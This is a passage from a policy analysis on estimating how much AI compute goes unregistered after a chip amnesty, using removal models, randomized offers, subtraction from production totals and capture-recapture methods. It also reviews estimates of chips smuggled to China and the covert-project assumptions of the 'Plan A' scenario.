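Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the size of hidden groups of people. They divide the number of people who used a service by the share of the hidden group that used it. *How much does the absence of the 'hidden population' from United Kingdom household surveys underestimate smoking prevalence?* calls this the multiplier method. If 500 drug users attended a clinic and a survey suggests that a quarter of all drug users did so, there are about 2,000 drug users in total. The method works only because the survey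 is independent of the clinic's records. An amnesty for chips has no equivalent of the survey unless the authority creates one.

Officials without a known registration rate may be tempted to borrow one from another field. The highest and lowest rates in the table are the extremes from past gun schemes, and they give minimum estimates of unregistered compute that differ by a factor of more than 900. Even the 95 percent rate is not a safe maximum, because a chip amnesty could do better. A government that borrows 50 percent from a gun buyback is assuming that companies with data centres are no more willing to comply than gun owners were. If 70 percent of the compute were actually registered, only about 21,000 H100-equivalents would remain unregistered, and the supposed minimum of 50,000 would be more than twice the true figure.

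The authority could instead try to bound q with evidence about chips. Suppose it finds an unregistered cluster of 6,000 H100-equivalents. Uptake is then at most 50,000 out of 56,000, or 89 percent. Putting that figure into the formula gives a minimum remainder of 6,000, which is just the cluster it already found.

An upper bound on the number of missing chips would help more to rule out very low uptake. If B were at most a million chips (the rough worldwide bound from Koopmanschap and Barten) and each chip were roughly one H100-equivalent, uptake would be at least 5 percent. This still leaves a huge range and does not raise the floor.

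The uptake rate also has to be the share of compute registered, not the share of owners registering. Suppose nine of ten owners each register a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, while the tenth leaves 21,000 unregistered. Uptake is 90 percent by owners but 30 percent by compute. Using the 90 percent figure would give a floor of 1,000 for unregistered compute, which is valid but 20,000 below the actual amount.

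### Holding a second round

Biologists sometimes estimate an animal population by trapping repeatedly without releasing what they catch. If the traps catch the same share of the remaining animals each time, the catch shrinks in a predictable way. *Removal modelling in ecology*, a systematic review, gives two main assumptions of the basic model: no animals enter or leave the population during the study, and each has a constant chance of capture.

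The same calculation works for registrations. Suppose the amnesty's first round brings in 600 clusters and a second round 240. If each round attracts a share p of the N clusters that are still unregistered, the first brings in pN and the second p(1 − p)N. The second count is therefore 1 − p times the first. Here that ratio is 0.4, so p is 0.6 and N is 600/0.6 = 1,000. In general, with counts c1 and c2,

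N = c1²/(c1 − c2).

Since 840 clusters have registered, 160 remain unregistered. The authority can check the formula by running a third round on the same terms, which should bring in about 96 more.

*Estimating the size of hidden populations from register data* (Ledberg and Wennberg, 2014) tested the method on 486 people in Sweden who had died of opiate overdoses. Hospital records showed that 262 of them had received inpatient care for substance misuse in the five years before they died. Using only the dates of first admission and dividing the five years into two periods, the method gave an estimate of 462 people in total. Dividing them into more periods gave estimates between 431 and 461. These estimates are fairly close to the true total, given that the method used no data on the other 224 people. However, the patients had no reason to time their first admission to suit a register, whereas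 chip owners can choose which round to join.

The formula underestimates the total, and so gives a floor, if the second round attracts a smaller share of those left than the first round attracted of everyone. If the share is larger, the estimate is too high. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015), in *Correspondence*, ran simulations with a true total of 1,000. The formula gave about 714 on average when the chance of registering fell from 50 percent in the first round to 30 percent in the second, and 1,271 when it rose from 50 to 60 percent.

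The share would normally be expected to fall, because the most willing owners register first. Suppose there are 1,400 clusters, and the owners of 400 of them would never register on these terms. The owners of the other 1,000 respond exactly as the formula assumes, so the rounds bring in 600 and 240 clusters and the estimate is again 1,000. The formula then implies that 160 clusters remain unregistered, when there are actually 560. A third round would still bring in the predicted 96, so the check would not expose the problem. The formula can't detect owners with no chance of registering, and these are likely to include the ones with forbidden projects. Ledberg and Wennberg found that their method tolerates moderate differences between individuals but becomes biased when many have no chance of appearing in the records.

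The opposite error, an overestimate, occurs if the authority improves its offer between rounds. If the true total were 900, the first round would have attracted two-thirds of the clusters. If better terms then attracted 240 of the remaining 300, or 80 percent, the formula would still give 1,000, implying that 160 clusters were missing when only 60 were. Stronger enforcement between rounds could have the same effect even if the terms stayed the same.

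Owners who wait because they expect a better offer distort the estimate even more, because each one lowers the first count and raises the second. In every case in the table, the true total is 1,000 clusters, of which 160 are still unregistered after two rounds. The cases differ only in how many owners wait for the second round when they would otherwise have joined the first.

| Clusters whose owners wait | First round | Second round | Estimated total | Estimated remainder |
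|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 240 | 1,000 | 160 |
| 50 | 550 | 290 | 1,163 | 323 |
| 100 | 500 | 340 | 1,563 | 723 |
| 150 | 450 | 390 | 3,375 | 2,535 |
| 200 | 400 | 440 | no valid answer | no valid answer |

A first round can also attract people who would soon have come forward anyway. Sanchez Villalba's *On the effects of repeated tax amnesties* found that amnesties in the Argentine province of Tucumán raised revenue temporarily by speeding up collection but had no long-term effect. If a chip amnesty did the same, its first count would be unusually high and its second unusually low, so the estimate would be too low.

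The two rounds also need to be close together. According to Dawn's *The tax amnesty crutch* (2017), tax evaders in Pakistan declared 1.12 billion rupees in 1958 and 920 million in 1968. The formula gives a total of about 6.3 billion from these figures, which is meaningless because people had ten years to hide new money. AI chips change hands and go out of date much faster, so even a one-year gap could be too long. The authority can partly correct for this by counting, in the second round, only clusters that already existed and were unregistered when the first round opened. It would also have to check whether anyone had split a cluster and registered half in each round.

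Small numbers also make the estimate imprecise. Ledberg and Wennberg concluded that for a population of about 500, at least 55 percent must appear in the records for the estimate to be reasonably accurate. In Böhning and van der Heijden's simulations with 1,000 members, the standard deviation of the estimates was 59 when members had a constant 50 percent chance of registering, and 262 when the chance was 30 percent. The authority should therefore use the low end of the likely range as its floor, and that may be no higher than the number of clusters already registered.

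Böhning and van der Heijden prefer a method that counts the members who appear on both occasions. That method won't work for an amnesty, because an owner who registered in the first round has no reason to register again. In a reply published with Böhning and van der Heijden's erratum, Ledberg and Wennberg explain that they designed their method for cases where a first registration may completely change the chance of another. A chip register fits that description well, even if it violates the other assumptions.

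The authority could also study how late registrants differ from early ones. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) models people as varying in how averse they are to responding, with each additional request bringing in some who are more averse. If smuggled chips were more common in the second round than in the first, they might be more common still among the owners who never register. But that model starts from a known group of recipients. Without knowing how many owners there are, the authority can't tell whether the second round brought in most of the reluctant ones or hardly any.

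### Varying the terms at random

With two rounds, the authority has to guess whether the response changed because of the terms, the timing or the owners. It can separate these effects by making different offers at the same time and assigning them at random, but it needs a list of owners to contact. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census of existing chips based on chip makers' records and any government registries. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them, so the list could be fairly long.

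Suppose the authority has a list of 1,000 buyers who all still own their unregistered chips. It offers half of them partial forgiveness and the other half full forgiveness. If 200 of the first 500 register and 275 of the second 500 do, uptake is 40 percent with partial forgiveness and 55 percent with full forgiveness. The authority can calculate these rates because it knows how many owners it wrote to. The 15-point gap can't be due to timing or public opinion, since both groups received their letters at the same time. It could partly be due to chance, and the 95 percent margin of error is about 6 points either way.

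We can also use the experiment to learn about the owners who would register only on the better terms, if we assume, as *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) does for surveys, that anyone who would respond to a small incentive would also respond to a larger one. Under that assumption, 40 percent of the buyers would register on either set of terms, 15 percent would register only for full forgiveness, and 45 percent would not register at all.

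Suppose inspectors find past export violations at 10 percent of the registrants offered the less generous terms and 22 percent of those offered full forgiveness. Among every 100 buyers offered full forgiveness, about 12 of the 55 registrants have a violation. The 40 who would have registered anyway should account for 4 of those. The other 8 or so must be among the 15 whom the better terms persuaded, a rate of 54 percent. This suggests that violations are common among reluctant owners, though the rate could be different among the 45 percent who never responded.

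The calculation should use the violations inspectors find, not the ones owners admit. Survey researchers disagree about how incentives affect the quality of people's answers, and forgiveness may well make owners more candid. The admitted violation rate among registrants could then rise even if the better terms attracted no new violators. Generous terms might also deter some owners from registering, such as those who suspect a trap or expect a better offer later.

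Reminders may be more useful to vary than money. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports a survey of researchers that randomly varied rewards and reminders. About 1.9 percent of those who received neither completed it, compared with 4.5 percent of those who received two types of reward and two reminders. The reminders had much more effect than the rewards. An authority could therefore start by varying the number of letters it sends, which is cheaper than varying the forgiveness and easier to defend as fair. But even with the best combination, more than 95 percent of the researchers did not complete the survey, so an estimate for the whole group would depend heavily on extrapolation.

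In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) checked such extrapolations against official records for the whole population. They gave people randomly chosen incentives to take part in a survey about the labour market. Participants and non-participants had very different labour-market outcomes, even after adjustment for observable characteristics. *Selection in Surveys* reports that a range of existing correction methods gave answers that were either too vague or far from the truth. The researchers' own model, which used the random incentives and allowed people to differ in two unobserved ways, came closer. An authority would have sales records for the buyers on its list, but no equivalent records of what they did with their chips.

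A chip experiment would also be harder to run than a survey. Large owners often share lawyers, who would soon notice that their clients had received different offers. Owners with the worse offer might then wait for the better one, which would exaggerate the gap between the groups. If the list had only 40 owners, 20 in each group, a 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 31 points, so the authority couldn't rule out that the better terms had reduced uptake.

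The experiment covers only buyers on the list, which is its main limitation. If 450 listed buyers would refuse either offer, the results would be the same whether there were no unlisted owners or 500. Random selection makes the two groups comparable with each other, but not with owners who never received a letter. In the alleged scheme with the replica servers, the manufacturer's sales records would have named a company in Southeast Asia as the buyer of about $2.5 billion of servers. A letter about the diverted servers would have gone to that company, and the Chinese customers who reportedly received them would not have been on the list.

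The experiment can still provide a more defensible maximum uptake rate than a gun buyback can. Unlisted owners are probably less likely to be detected than listed owners, so they have less reason to register. Suppose 55 percent of listed compute registers on the more generous terms, and unlisted owners, offered the same terms through a public announcement, register 10,000 H100-equivalents. If their uptake was also at most 55 percent, they have at least about 8,200 H100-equivalents still unregistered. This minimum would not hold if many unlisted owners were second-hand buyers who were glad to register.

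### Assumptions and warning signs

| Calculation | Main assumption | Likely error | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified registrations | Inspectors recognise false entries, and serial numbers expose duplicates | Too high if false entries survive; otherwise lower than the true amount unregistered before the amnesty | Repeated serial numbers, chips that don't run, large entries without a visit, factory dates after the announcement |
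| Maximum uptake rate | Actual uptake, measured in compute, was no higher than q | Remainder too high if q is too low; too low if q is too high | A rate borrowed from another field, a best guess used as a maximum, a rate based on numbers of owners |
| Two rounds | The population stays the same, and the second round attracts no larger a share of those left than the first did of everyone | Too low if the rest are more reluctant or would never register; too high if terms improve or owners wait | A second count close to or above the first, rumours of a better offer, new chips in the second round, a third count far from the prediction |
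| Random terms for known buyers | Better terms put nobody off, owners don't react to each other's offers, and listed buyers still own the chips | Uptake rate probably too high for unlisted owners, which makes a floor based on it too low | Owners comparing letters, very small groups, many buyers who have resold their chips, many registrants who weren't on the list |

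## Subtracting registered chips from chips produced

Registrations can't show how many AI chips exist, but chip makers' sales can. An authority that knows how much compute the makers have sold can subtract what has broken or gone out of service, what sits in holdings too small to register, and what is already on the register. The rest is unregistered. As a formula,

A = P − L − E − R,

where A is, as before, the compute still unregistered after an amnesty, P is compute produced, L is compute lost or retired, E is exempt compute, and R is everything on the register, including entries from before the amnesty.

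To get a floor for A, the authority uses the lowest plausible P and the highest plausible L and E. This calculation requires no assumption about how willing owners are to register. False entries increase R, so they can only lower this floor, whereas they could inflate the one in the previous section.

### A short supply chain

Subtraction is practical because very few companies make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years.

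China is the hardest part of the total to count. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, but outsiders have to estimate Huawei's output from its parts. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) starts from reports that TSMC made between 2 and 3 million processor dies for Huawei. Each Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, which leaves 750,000 to 1.125 million chips. The top of that range is 50 percent above the bottom, and the range excludes chips made by SMIC, China's own leading manufacturer. A lower bound would have to use the 750,000 figure.

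### From revenue to a world total

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public totals, which cover Nvidia's and AMD's data-centre processors, Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, and Huawei's chips. They leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are much fewer. If Meta or Microsoft registered these chips, the authority would have to exclude them from R because they were never counted in P.

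Nvidia makes up most of the total, and the estimate starts from its published accounts. In recent years, computing products have brought in 80 to 85 percent of its data-centre revenue, and networking equipment has brought in the rest. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data mostly ignores the networking revenue and assumes that 95 to 99 percent of the computing revenue comes from hardware rather than software or cloud services. Dividing the hardware revenue by the likely price of each chip gives the number sold.

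Suppose Nvidia earned $100 billion from computing products at an average of $30,000 per chip. If hardware made up 97 percent of that revenue, Nvidia sold 3.23 million chips. But if the hardware share could be as low as 95 percent and the price 10 percent higher, it might have sold only 2.88 million, or 11 percent fewer. The revenue figure is reliable, so most of the uncertainty comes from the price.

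Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia said that its five largest cloud and internet customers provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership data, Epoch AI splits that share among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates and the companies' investment spending. It assigns Google's and Amazon's in-house chips to those two companies, and all of Huawei's chips to China.

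The result is a set of market shares rather than a list of chips. For example, the research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024. Meta had said at the start of that year that it planned to buy 340,000, and it never confirmed whether it did. If Meta registered 224,000 chips, the authority could not tell from these figures whether Meta had left 116,000 unregistered or changed its plans.

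### 20.2 million of what?

Koopmanschap and Barten's world total of 20.2 million comes from Epoch AI's ownership data. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of that total to particular companies and attributed the rest to China (1.12 million) and to other owners (3.36 million).

The units that Koopmanschap and Barten call "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent of the total, which implies a total near 20 million. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes 282,000 H100-equivalents as about a quarter of the compute that China had acquired by other means. Four times 282,000 is 1.13 million, almost exactly the figure Koopmanschap and Barten give for China.

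Subtracting a count of physical chips from a total in H100-equivalents would overstate the gap, because each of Nvidia's newer chips is equivalent to more than two H100s. If the owners of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents registered 7.85 million physical chips, and an official subtracted that number from 20.2 million, the official would calculate a gap of about 12.4 million instead of the actual 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

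Epoch AI's *FAQ* and the draft treaty also define an H100-equivalent differently. The *FAQ* uses a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, or its 16-bit speed if it can't do 8-bit arithmetic. The draft treaty uses 16-bit speed for all chips. Most chips have about the same value under both definitions, but an authority should use the same one to calculate P and R.

The 20.2 million figure appears to be for the end of 2025. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found earlier, it would have reached roughly 41 million by the end of September 2026. The count from a register compiled that autumn would need to be subtracted from a production total for the same date.

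### How quickly the floor shrinks

Suppose a worldwide register contains exactly the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI has traced to companies. Subtracting these from the 20.2 million produced leaves 4.5 million. The table then subtracts allowances for error and loss, both as percentages of the 20.2 million, and leaves out exempt holdings for now.

| Production overstated by at most | Lost or retired at most | Still in use at least | Minimum unregistered |
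|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20.2 million | 4.5 million |
| 5% | 3% | 18.6 million | 2.9 million |
| 10% | 8% | 16.6 million | 0.9 million |
| 15% | 8% | 15.6 million | none |

The floor disappears once the two allowances add up to about 22 percent. That margin is less generous than it may sound, because even a 5 percent limit on overstatement is hard to defend. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's Hopper chips, discussed earlier, was 7.5 percent too high, and a floor can't depend on the low Blackwell estimate to offset that error.

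Losses are easier to bound because most AI chips are new. If the stock grew 2.6-fold during 2025, chips more than a year old made up only 38 percent of it at the end of the year. Losing 8 percent of the whole stock would then mean losing about a fifth of those older chips, if all the newer ones still worked. Older chips also provide less compute. An Nvidia A100, the model before the H100, counts as about a third of an H100-equivalent.

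Delivery times may matter more than either. Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The chips can then take weeks or months to reach a data centre and start running. On the same growth figure, the world added an average of about 1 million H100-equivalents a month in 2025. A two-month delay would leave about 2 million of them sold but not yet with anyone who could register them, which would reduce the floor in the second row to about 0.8 million. The authority can avoid this by setting a cut-off date for production and allowing time for registration. For example, it could count the chips produced by the end of December and subtract those of them that were registered by the following June.

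An error that is small relative to the total can also be large relative to the remainder. The April 2026 correction removed a double count of some of Oracle's Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI had included under both Oracle and "Other". This cut the world total by around 5 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 3.36 million for "Other". If that is the corrected figure, the earlier one was about 4.4 million, and the correction cut it by more than a fifth. If it is the uncorrected figure, "Other" should be about 2.4 million. The first is more likely, because they cite another Epoch AI page that they consulted in May.

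One accounting mistake was therefore 20 times as large as the hypothetical amnesty that brought in 50,000 H100-equivalents. Such an amnesty would reduce the remainder by 50,000, which is too small a change to detect in an estimate this imprecise. Subtraction using revenue data can show that a global register is missing millions of H100-equivalents, but not whether a typical amnesty has found most of what was missing in one country.

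Chip makers' records would help a great deal. With an exact production count and losses of at most 3 percent, the floor in this example would be 3.9 million. The authority could also match serial numbers to list the missing chips and the first buyer of each. Under the scheme described earlier, unclaimed deposits would give a similar list for new chips.

### Owners nobody has traced

Most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents in "Other" probably belong to companies that are open about having them, rather than being hidden compute. "Other" is what remains after Epoch AI assigns chips to the owners it follows. It also includes some owners for which Epoch AI has confident estimates, such as Tesla, which it groups there to keep its charts simple.

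CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is another example. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that would be about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of all the compute under "Other". Dozens of smaller companies also rent out chips, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Other owners in this group include national laboratories, ordinary companies that run their own models, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Nvidia made about 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025 to such projects, though companies seem to own most of those chips.

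Tracing more of these owners would not change A, because a chip can have a well-known owner and still be missing from the register. But it would let the authority write to shell companies it doesn't yet know about, as it already can to a known owner such as CoreWeave.

The ownership data also would not reveal a known owner that hides some of its chips. Epoch AI traces chips through sales, so a company with a million traced chips could move 20,000 of them to an undeclared site without changing the figures.

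The Chinese category covers chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels or from Huawei, whether or not the state has any say over them. If China takes no part in the register, its 1.12 million H100-equivalents are not in the target population and should be subtracted from P. Subtracting them lowers the floor from 2.9 million to 1.9 million with allowances of 5 and 3 percent, and leaves no positive floor with allowances of 10 and 8 percent.

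### Splitting off the small clusters

The subtraction also requires an estimate of E, the exempt compute. Nobody has published a list of cluster sizes for the owners under "Other", so an analyst would have to assume how they are distributed. A common choice for sizes that vary widely is a Pareto distribution, in which the number of clusters larger than x is proportional to 1/x^α. A lower α puts more of the compute in a few very large clusters and less in small ones.

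If the smallest cluster has m H100-equivalents and the largest M, the share of compute in clusters above a threshold t is

(M^(1−α) − t^(1−α)) / (M^(1−α) − m^(1−α)),

or ln(M/t)/ln(M/m) when α is exactly 1. The table applies this to the 3.36 million under "Other", with clusters ranging from one eight-chip server to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Registration threshold | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
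| 16 | 3.35 million | 3.11 million | 2.37 million |
| 100 | 3.28 million | 2.46 million | 0.93 million |
| 1,000 | 3.05 million | 1.64 million | 0.27 million |
| 10,000 | 2.32 million | 0.82 million | 0.07 million |

The choice of α makes fairly little difference at a threshold of 16, but at 1,000 it changes the amount that should be on the register by a factor of 11. A floor has to use the highest defensible α, so calculating one requires evidence about α.

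Data centre counts allow a rough estimate of α. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts and 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Raising the size threshold a hundredfold therefore reduces the number of sites by a factor of 7.5 to 90. If data centre sizes follow a Pareto distribution, α is between 0.44 and 0.98. This suggests that large sites hold most of the compute and that the right-hand column is too pessimistic.

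The test has weaknesses. Most of those data centres held no AI chips in 2023, and the counts probably missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. The counts also included the buildings of the largest cloud companies, whose chips are not under "Other". Without those companies, the largest cluster may be much smaller, and reducing M from 100,000 to 20,000 lowers the middle figure at a threshold of 1,000 from 1.64 million to 1.29 million. There is also no reason to expect one curve to describe both a university's two servers and CoreWeave's largest site.

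An authority could avoid the Pareto assumption by calculating how many exempt clusters would be needed to explain the whole gap. With the floor of 2.9 million and a threshold of 16, the gap would require more than 180,000 separate owners or sites, each with about half a million dollars' worth of chips. That is hard to believe, so most of the missing compute must belong on the register. At a threshold of 1,000, only 2,900 clusters just below the limit would be needed. That is unlikely but much harder to rule out, so a cautious floor for eligible compute would be close to zero.

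### Chips smuggled to China

Since October 2022, the United States has banned exports of its best AI chips to China. Smugglers have supplied them anyway, so researchers have had to estimate the size of a trade that the people involved want to hide.

Grunewald and Fist's study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, models two routes for chips into China. On the first, small shell companies buy chips from resellers in other countries and ship them to China under false labels. Reporters had found around 70 Chinese vendors openly advertising banned chips, so the study assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Roughly the middle of both ranges, 75 vendors each selling 130 chips a month, comes to 117,000 chips a year.

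The other route uses real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts. The model includes one to ten of them, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 percent on to China. Grunewald and Fist thought it 75 percent likely that only the shell-company route was in major use, 20 percent likely that both were, and 5 percent likely that their framework was wrong. They ran the model many times with random values from these ranges. The median result for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

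The estimate depends most on sales per vendor. The average in news reports was only about 200 chips per vendor a year, which would give 15,000 chips a year from 75 vendors. The higher estimate depends on there being a few large dealers. There is some evidence of these, including reported deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips.

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averaged two calculations. One is similar to the vendor model of Grunewald and Fist. The other starts from known cases of alleged diversion, which total 282,000 H100-equivalents, and scales that total up to account for undetected cases.

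Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000. One is the alleged replica-server scheme described earlier. The indictment specifically states that about $510 million of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and is a small example of the subtraction method. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could find servers equivalent to about 86,000, leaving 50,000 unexplained. They may be in China, in a warehouse or in a data centre that Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

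The estimated total depends on the assumed detection rate. If investigators and journalists have found 80 percent of diverted compute, the 282,000 scales up to about 350,000, and if they have found 10 percent, it scales up to 2.8 million. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25 percent and then discounts the allegations because many are unproven, which brings the median for this calculation to 530,000. It based the detection rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a rate borrowed from another field is no more reliable here than in an estimate of amnesty uptake.

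The published estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, building on Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024. Epoch AI also adopted several of Grunewald and Fist's ranges.

None of these figures is a lower bound, and the closest thing to one is far smaller. A plea deal in one American case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, used shipping data to identify 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is enough for about 450 chips at $30,000 each. Most smuggling surely leaves no such trail, but getting from hundreds or thousands of documented chips to 660,000 depends on modelling.

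### Where smuggled chips go in the subtraction

Smuggled chips are already in the production total, because Nvidia recorded them as sold when it shipped them. An authority running a worldwide register should not add 660,000 for smuggling to its remainder, since that would count them twice.

For a national register, P has to be the compute on the country's territory, which is imports plus domestic production minus exports. Epoch AI's data do not help much with this, because they show where chip owners are headquartered, not where they keep their chips. If smugglers move 50,000 H100-equivalents from Malaysia to Shenzhen, Malaysia's P will be too high by that amount, and its government could spend years looking for chips that have left the country.

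China would have the opposite problem. A register listing all 1.12 million officially sold H100-equivalents would seem complete when the government compared it with official sales, but would cover only 63 percent of the total if there were also 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Across Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, coverage would range from 41 to 79 percent.

But the Chinese owners of smuggled chips may not be hiding them from their own government. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is legal in China. The Chinese government might therefore find many of them easily if it wanted to, and the owners might register them at home with little fear. Whether China would share that register with the United States matters most for the kind of agreement discussed next.

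### The covert project in *Plan A*

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to locate all existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones, and move old and new chips into data centres that the other side can inspect. Each side assumes the other will cheat as much as it can.

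The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. He says the scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

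In the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The missing 1.5 percent would be 3 million if it referred to the same total, so the two percentages must describe different things. They are consistent if the 1.5 percent refers to one country's chips and that country has about 33 million. If that country is China, it would hold a sixth of the world's compute, compared with roughly 9 percent in Epoch AI's figures if they include smuggled chips. The mismatch might also arise because the project diverted its chips a few years earlier, when the total was smaller.

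Current data suggest that finding 98.5 percent of the world's compute would be ambitious. Epoch AI has traced 78 percent of it to a company, and Koopmanschap and Barten's rough bound of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for would raise that to about 95 percent. If the governments had to find 98.5 percent of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, they could miss only about 300,000. Since 660,000 have already been smuggled into China, the governments would have to find more than half of those even if they located every other chip in the world. If the 98.5 percent applied to China alone, they could miss only about 27,000 and would have to find 96 percent of the smuggled ones.

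The governments in *Plan A* would have tools that today's researchers lack, including full customer records and on-site inspectors. The scenario is also set several years from now, when chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would be a small part of the total, provided the agreement, or better enforcement before it, had stopped the smuggling. But the estimate assumes a great deal of compulsory access, and a voluntary register would supply only part of the information.

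*Plan A* tolerates the missing chips because it expects a covert project to progress slowly. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country using its hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The reasoning is that AI progress depends heavily on compute, and the covert project has far less of it than everyone else.

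One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement disputed that step, arguing that researchers will probably discover and publish a far more efficient way to train AI, after which a modest amount of hardware could be enough. A defender replied that *Plan A* includes significant efforts to slow such discoveries. If those efforts failed, the covert project's small share of world compute would offer little reassurance. Its 500,000 H100-equivalents are also five times the highest single-cluster threshold in any of the proposals compared earlier.

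## Comparing the register with an independent list

Subtraction relies on a production total, and a small error in that total can be larger than the result. An authority can avoid using the total by compiling a second list of clusters without consulting the register, then counting the clusters that appear on both.

Suppose a register holds 400 clusters. Researchers separately survey clusters, using satellite images or building permits for example, and find 150, of which 120 are on the register. If the authority confirms that each of the other 30 exists, is large enough to register and isn't on the register under another name, then at least 30 clusters are unregistered.

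The overlap also provides an estimate of how many clusters are on neither list. The survey found 120 of the 400 registered clusters, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of the unregistered ones, there must be 100 of those, including 70 that nobody has seen. As a formula,

clusters on neither list = (register only × survey only) / both = 280 × 30 / 120 = 70.

Biologists use the same reasoning to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* credits the idea to Laplace, who used it in 1786 to estimate the population of France.

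The estimate of 100 unregistered clusters has a 95 percent margin of error of about 33 either way from chance alone. A smaller survey that found only 15 clusters, 12 of them registered, would give the same estimate but with a margin of about 125, so the authority could be sure of only the three unregistered clusters it had seen.

### When the lists are related

The figure of 70 is correct only if the survey is equally likely to find registered and unregistered clusters. Departures from this are measured by the odds ratio, which is the odds that the survey finds a registered cluster divided by the odds that it finds an unregistered one. The ratio is 1 if the lists are independent. Otherwise, the authority has to multiply the 70 by the ratio.

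| Odds ratio | Share of unregistered clusters the survey found | On neither list | Total unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59% | 21 | 51 |
| 1 | 30% | 70 | 100 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 210 | 240 |
| 10 | 4% | 700 | 730 |

The same two lists are consistent with every row. Two lists aren't enough to calculate the odds ratio, because that requires the number of clusters on neither list.

The authority may still be able to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. A company that hides a cluster from the register will probably also avoid press releases and conspicuous buildings. Honest owners can create the same pattern, since a famous company is likely to both register its clusters and announce them, while an obscure one may do neither. In both cases the odds ratio is above 1 and the estimate of 100 is too low. The authority can then treat 100 as a lower bound, as long as the owners missing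 from one list are also harder to find on the other.

A survey that targets non-registrants has the opposite problem and tends to give too high an estimate. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their main ways of finding undeclared data centres, but few people would bother to report a registered one. Suppose tips lead the authority to 20 clusters, of which 15 are unregistered. The formula would then give 400 × 15 / 5 = 1,200 unregistered clusters, which is probably far too many. The tips still show that there are at least 15.

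Surveyors can cause the same error by skipping sites they know are registered, so they should finish their search before they see the register.

### Names, dates and invisible clusters

Officials also have to recognise when two entries describe the same cluster. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that developers often work through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. If the register lists Meta and a building permit lists Wildcat, an official could easily miss the match. Missing 10 of the 120 matches would raise the estimate of unregistered clusters from 100 to 145. It would also raise the supposedly firm floor from 30 to 40 by counting 10 registered clusters as unregistered.

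The two lists may also divide up the same buildings differently. Slow Boring, a policy newsletter, describes two data centres in Virginia, NTT's VA-1 and VA-2, separated by a restaurant and a concrete-coating business. Epoch AI would probably count them as one data centre, because it groups nearby buildings that share an owner or operator. A register that counts buildings would have two entries for them.

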